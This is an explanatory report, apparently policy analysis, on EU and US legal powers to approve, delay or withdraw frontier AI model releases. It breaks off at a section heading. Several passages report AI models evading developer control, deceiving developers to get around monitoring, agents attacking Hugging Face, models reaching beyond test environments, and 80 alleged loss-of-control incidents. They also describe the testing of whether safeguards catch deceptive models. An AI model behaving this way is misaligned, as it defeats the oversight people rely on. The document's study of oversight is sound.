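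In its first four months, the Commission used the mildest of its powers several times and threatened to use the strongest. There was no public report of it restricting or recalling a model or fining a developer. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this doesn't show that the powers are ineffective. But the November questions reveal a practical weakness of supervising models after release. Officials have to learn what a dangerous model has done before they can recall it, and they depend on the developer for much of that information.

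### Conformity assessment

The closest thing to a binding approval requirement in the AI Act is the conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the Act, a system is a product with a purpose, and it is legally separate from any general-purpose model it runs on. If a software company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on one of OpenAI's models, the tool is high-risk and needs an assessment, but the model doesn't need one, whatever its capabilities.

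The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the uses in the first group, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The second group is AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Under the Act, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its name) may not sell a high-risk system until it has gone through the assessment. The assessment checks the system against requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on electrical goods in Europe. A provider that sells a high-risk system without an assessment can be fined up to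 €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The Act's assessment requirement is a gate in the sense used here only for products that an outside body must assess. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool or of most police software does the assessment itself, although releasing the product without one is unlawful. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, an independent body must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied official EU technical standards. If the police or immigration authorities are to use the biometric system, the national market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, takes the place of that independent body. Many medical devices also need an outside assessment under their own rules.

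### The emergency derogation

Article 46 contains the waiver for this check, which EU lawyers call a derogation. A market surveillance authority can allow a particular high-risk system onto the market in its own country before the conformity assessment is complete. Someone must make a justified request, and there must be exceptional reasons of one of these kinds:

- public security;
- the protection of people's life and health;
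- environmental protection;
- the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

An authorisation under Article 46 lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The article sets no maximum number of days, but it requires the parties to complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The derogation is narrower in this respect than the FDA's emergency use authorisation, because a European authority can allow a system into use before the formal procedure is finished but may not lower the standard the system has to meet.

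The national authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about the authorisation. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If one objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified. The national authority must withdraw it if the Commission finds it unjustified. Products under older EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follow the emergency rules in those laws instead.

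Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation in an urgent case involving public security, or when there is a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during the use or without undue delay afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system has produced. For example, during a flood, a civil protection agency could start using an unassessed system that ranks emergency calls and apply for authorisation the same day.

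Article 46 is a real emergency waiver, and someone looking for one in EU law could easily mistake it for the waiver in a takeover scenario. Suppose a European government wanted a developer to release a new frontier model immediately during a large cyberattack. Article 46 would not help, because the model would not need a conformity assessment. If the police wanted to use a system built on that model to judge the reliability of evidence, Article 46 could let them start sooner. The authorisation would cover only that system in one country and would not affect the release of the underlying model.

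### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

In 2026 even hiring and police systems didn't yet need the assessment. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, the postponement covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of their providers, including the duty to have a system assessed before sale.

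The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards companies need in order to comply, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will start in 2027 and 2028 even if the standards are still unfinished. A system already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if its provider significantly changes the design.

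Unlike an Article 46 authorisation, the postponement applied to every provider and didn't depend on an emergency. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to it under the ordinary legislative procedure, which took about eight months. They didn't change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers over those models took effect on 2 August 2026.

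## Can a US state block a release?

As of early December 2026, no US state could block the release of a frontier model. Three states had passed laws covering the companies that build these models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 takes effect in stages over 2027 and 2028. All three share the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

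Under that template, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but decides for itself what the framework says. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed a stricter rule that banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor vetoed it, and New York's governor signed it but replaced it three months later.

### Who the laws cover

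All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and any other training the developer adds later. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens is just over the EU threshold, but it would need more than eight times as many operations to fall under the American laws.

Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. But SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large developers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and New York and Illinois have copied that limit. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained a frontier model before it had much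 revenue would have legal duties in California but wouldn't risk a fine under SB 53 for ignoring them.

The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
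- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

### What developers must publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, says that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of the three state laws, but the EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

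California requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, but it does not require anyone in state government to read the report before customers get the model. For a smaller developer, the report covers little more than contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that developers already publish with new models can serve as the report.

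Developers must also tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. One category is loss of control of a model, which counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on widening the definition to include incidents like that attack.

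Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has followed its own framework and complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

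| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Report on a new model | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
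| Statement filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The five-part test in each state

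In California, nobody outside the company has to act before a release. A large developer that releases a model without its transparency report breaks the law, but it can fix this by writing the report. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. SB 53 doesn't provide for an emergency waiver, and one would change little because the developer needs only its own report.

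New York comes closer to requiring approval before release. From January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must also have paid its share of that office's costs.

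The statement, however, lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the office can contact. One current statement covers any number of new models. A developer meets the requirement by filing and paying the fees, and the act doesn't require the office to approve the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the fees owed.

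A future head of the office might try to expand this requirement. The office decides what information the statement must contain and can write rules to implement the act, so it could require safety test results and treat a filing without them as incomplete. But the act refers only to additional "reporting or publication requirements" and doesn't mention rejecting a filing because a model is dangerous. The developer would probably sue an official who rejected a filing for that reason.

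Illinois has a similar filing requirement, with the same penalty of $1,000 a day. Its law is the only one of the three with an outside reviewer, an auditor who checks a company's compliance once a year. A developer may release several models between audits, though. If an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own framework, the company must publish the finding and may have to pay a penalty, but its models can stay on the market. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose their risks and investors evaluate them. Akerman notes that SB 315 doesn't empower Illinois to judge which models are good or bad.

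None of the three laws gives officials the European Commission's power to order a model off the market. A governor might be able to suspend a state law under general emergency powers. Suspending one of these laws would relieve a developer of duties to publish, report or file, none of which requires anyone's consent.

### The ban that two states dropped

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or help cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the parts that drew most criticism: new liability for harms, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and a duty on cloud computing companies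 to identify their customers. The bill also required outside audits.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and appointed a group of experts to propose it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, followed the experts' report and dropped SB 1047's audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

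New York's legislature had passed its own version of the ban in June 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

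The amendment replaced the entire original article. The new text does not ban unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The law now follows the Californian template, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and adds the disclosure statement.

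New York may have had the ban in force for about a week. The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and the amendment that moved the date to January 2027 came eight days later. The law firm A&O Shearman had not expected this. Its summary, written soon after Hochul signed the original act, gave January 2027 as the starting date.

Even so, neither version of the ban would have required a company to get approval before releasing a model. Suppose a company's tests show its new model can help design a pathogen. The company adds filters, judges the remaining risk reasonable and releases the model. The attorney general could have argued later that the risk was unreasonable, but a court would have had to decide after the public already had the model.

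The ban would still have mattered more than anything in the present laws, because the legislature set the test of "unreasonable risk" and a company could not rewrite it. If the ban had been suspended in an emergency, a developer could have lawfully released a model it knew was unreasonably dangerous. No current state law contains a ban on dangerous releases that a governor could suspend.

### How a company's framework gains legal force

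SB 53 gives legal force to the safety frameworks that developers used to follow by choice. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't comply. If the framework requires certain safeguards before a model with a certain capability is released, releasing the model without them is unlawful in California. This is the strongest argument that a state can block a release.

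But the company can change the framework. Under SB 53, it must review the framework every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The state cannot reject the change, even if the justification is weak. A company that found a safeguard inconvenient could remove it from the framework, say that competitors had made it pointless, and release the model without it. SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether a change takes effect when the company makes it or when the company publishes it. Because the law allows 30 days for publication, a company might claim that the change took effect immediately. The attorney general could answer that the company had to comply with its published framework until it published another.

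In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models. A company can weaken its SB 53 framework in the same way and still comply with the law, as long as it publishes and explains the change. Under the five-part test, the developer holds the power to waive the requirement and may use it for commercial reasons, without an emergency.

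Supporters of SB 53 value it for the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. On this view, requiring approval in 2025 would have been premature, because nobody knew which tests an approving body should use.

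In the same report, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final law. They want California to strengthen checks on companies' claims, make sure the state learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone proper safety testing "before they allow models to be deployed", which would require making release conditional in some way.

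Critics doubt that disclosure will do enough in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against making SB 53 the national rule, quoting a warning from the experts Newsom appointed after his veto that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group also says that all three top developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them over the past two years. Anthropic's change of February 2026 and OpenAI's clause about competitors lend this some support. The two sides disagree more about how long it is safe to keep collecting evidence than about what SB 53 does.

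### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, along with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

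The dispute was about when those safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, are necessary. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

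OpenAI's reply has two weak points. First, the company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model, so it was explaining its own rule just as it had to apply it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Second, OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

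A court might still hesitate to fine a company for following a plausible reading of a document that the company wrote voluntarily and could have amended. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could help OpenAI against a claim that it misled the public about its compliance. The exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework.

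Only California's attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to be no public record of a penalty or finding since. Even if the Midas Project was right, the complaint could not have delayed the release, because customers already had the model and SB 53 provides only for a penalty afterwards. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by publishing a clearer, looser version of the rule before the launch. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

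### Auditors and a proposed shutdown power

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both on AI auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law will have to register with the state and meet standards of independence. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says neither law requires developers to have an audit to do business in California, although an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. The registration rule was due to start in 2029, and on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

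Those laws could supply reviewers for a future approval requirement, if the reviewers are independent enough. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

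On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

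These are proposals that the legislature would have to enact. The testing requirement could block a release only if a developer had to pass the tests before releasing a model, which the published summary doesn't specify. The shutdown order would be a power to withdraw a model after its release.

### How the laws could lose their force without an emergency

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order calls for a single national policy on AI and directs the attorney general to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener called it "outrageous" for the administration to attack the states' rules while doing nothing to regulate AI.

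A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law, and until then the law applies. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on implementing it. A successful case would go further than any waiver, because a court could strike down a state's rules permanently and for every developer.

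Congress could do the same by statute. According to Longe (2026), a commentator at the James Madison Institute, the White House published a policy framework in March 2026 that includes pre-emption, the replacement of state AI laws by federal law. Some of the bills before Congress have pre-emption clauses. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

California's SB 53 also has a less conspicuous exception for cases where the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose a Defense Department contract required a developer to supply a new model to several contractors at once and keep its existence secret. SB 53 would normally require the developer to publish a report by the time those contractors received the model. Because publishing the report would break the contract, the requirement would not apply to that release,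 and neither the federal government nor California would have to declare an emergency.

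## Does the US federal government require a review before release?

No federal rule in force in early December 2026 required developers to submit frontier models for review before release. Government scientists had tested dozens of models, some before release, with the developers' agreement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary review process. In September six companies signed an accord with him that relies on the companies' internal checks.

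### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government came closest to a general legal duty for large models under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied mainly to government agencies, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. But his administration also used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to require companies with large models to tell the government about their safety measures, as FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reported in July 2024. The companies did not have to wait for a response before releasing a model.

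Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The reporting duty lapsed with it because Congress had never written the duty into a statute. The revocation required no emergency and freed every developer at once, so it was a repeal rather than a waiver. The Biden White House had also collected promises on safety testing and transparency from 16 companies, but those were not legally binding.

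### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that doesn't license products. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. They remained in effect after Biden's order ended, although CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

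Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release and continue studying it afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do, not just how well it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

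An adverse finding has no legal effect of its own. NIST describes the benefits of the agreements as shared information, a better understanding of AI within government and "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a new model could break into power companies' networks, it could tell the developer and warn other agencies, one of which might have powers of its own. The developer could fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

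The centre's informal influence also shrank during 2026. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026), Burke described a body with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had also stopped publishing its research. This was a serious loss, because a critical public report is probably the strongest pressure a body without legal powers can put on a developer.

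Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Neither outcome would give the centre the power to block a release.

### The order of June 2026

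In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of his order on frontier models, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the delay to concern that the order could make the United States less competitive in AI. The government had also considered a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days, according to Mondaq.

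Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other security and technology officials first.
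3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could release the model to selected banks and power companies on 31 March and to everyone else later. Trump set no length for the partner stage, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days, or hardly any longer if the developer kept that stage short.

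Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3, including this process, may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The clause applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already have by law, so officials may still use an older statute against a particular model.

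Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the instruction to build and run the benchmark doesn't depend on their consent. The NSA may indeed assess a model without its developer's consent, though it would struggle to assess an unreleased model that the developer kept to itself. But the order doesn't ban a model's release based on the result, and a company may lawfully release a covered model on the day the NSA designates it.

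Ropes & Gray point out that, because the threshold is classified, even a willing developer may not know in advance whether its model meets it. They add that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with the final decision left to the agencies. This would make the designation more reliable, but a developer could still release a designated model without permission.

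### The framework that nobody may copy

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for steps 3 and 4. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

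The White House has not published the framework. Sources told Axios for a *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that companies had commented on a draft, but that officials at the August meeting didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final copy, so attendees have had to rely on memory. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had reported before the meeting that the leading companies hadn't yet seen any details. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the draft contained very little detail.

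What outsiders know of the contents also comes from unnamed people. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework has these main features:

- A covered model is closed (its weights are private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are exempt. The framework specifically rules out restricting them once they have been released.
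- During the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. A late version gives reviewers a more accurate picture of the product, but large changes are difficult for a developer whose launch is a few weeks away.

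The definition of a frontier model seems to depend largely on mutual understanding. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a new frontier model. Companies were also still asking how to contact the government about a model and who would review it. If a binding rule were this vague, a developer could reasonably claim not to know that it applied.

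The exemption for open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models later. The present framework could do little about foreign open models anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese families of open models.

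Some critics object to the secrecy itself. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be a security reason, since describing how the government tests cyber capabilities could help an adversary. But that reason better justifies classifying a benchmark than withholding the procedure for submitting a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

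In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. One of them is to assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start or resume only when the company's own leadership is satisfied, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains.

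### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

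The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work and someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

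The accord created no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors checked different things.

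For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December administration officials met the companies and announced dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
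| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

A company could release a new model in mid-December before hiring an auditor and still be on schedule. The board committee's date is only an aim, and CNA mentions no penalty for missing any date. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies carried out the accord.

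OpenAI acted earlier than the timetable required. In November it named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would get "deep access" to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord. It was also under pressure from California, whose attorney general sued it that week over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

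These evaluators can't stop a release under the accord, though they will see far more than an outsider normally does and may well find problems that OpenAI has missed. If one of them concludes that OpenAI's monitoring would not catch a deceptive model, it can report this to the company and the board committee, which can tell management to hold the model back. A company's board could already do that before the accord. If the committee lets the release go ahead, the accord gives neither the evaluator nor the White House any power to prevent it. The Associated Press points out that the companies can also limit evaluators' access or dispense with them.

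### Is the voluntary review compulsory in practice?

Several lawyers think developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Mondaq describes participation in the June process as possibly "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stays out may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) add in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer that doesn't take part may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner for other companies' models.

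According to Ropes & Gray, a voluntary practice that most of an industry follows tends to gradually become the standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. If a developer skipped the review and its model later helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could point out that every major competitor had submitted its models. The developer would have broken no rule by releasing the model, but it might find it harder to defend itself in court.

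The law firms wrote soon after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed, and were predicting its effects. None of them cites a company that lost a contract for staying out, and part of their job is to warn clients about remote risks. Levi and colleagues themselves note that the order contains no penalties for staying out and describe the American approach as "comparatively light-touch".

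The government's conduct that summer is better evidence for the lawyers' view. In June it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month, according to Forlini. After what happened to Anthropic, a leading American developer would have had good reason to cooperate with a request for early access, regardless of section 3(c).

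However, the pressure is strongest on a handful of American companies that build closed models and want to stay in the government's "good graces", as one source told Axios. Developers of open models are exempt from the framework, Chinese companies have little reason to care, and many firms with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers worry instead that the process will entrench "government-approved" closed models from the companies that took part in the discussions. A smaller company might also want to submit its model but not know how.

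There also appears to be no public case of a leading developer refusing a review and releasing its model anyway. Until that happens, nobody can be sure whether the government would retaliate. The lawyers are probably right that refusing would hurt the largest American developers, but wrong if they mean that the prospect of harm works like a legal requirement. Officials decide case by case how much pressure to apply, and a company can't look up what it has to do to satisfy them.

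In an emergency, officials who wanted a new model in use immediately could finish their review in an afternoon, since the 30 days are a maximum, or tell the developer not to submit the model at all. Unlike the health secretary and the FDA when they authorise an unlicensed vaccine, they would not have to declare an emergency, find a legal ground or publish their reasons. Bills before Congress would make some reviews mandatory, but under the rules in force in December 2026 the developer could lawfully release the model without any review.

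## How was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn without a licensing law?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump ordered the voluntary review process, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreign nationals could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had already released both, and no law had required it to get permission first. Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide the same day.

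### From release to shutdown in three days

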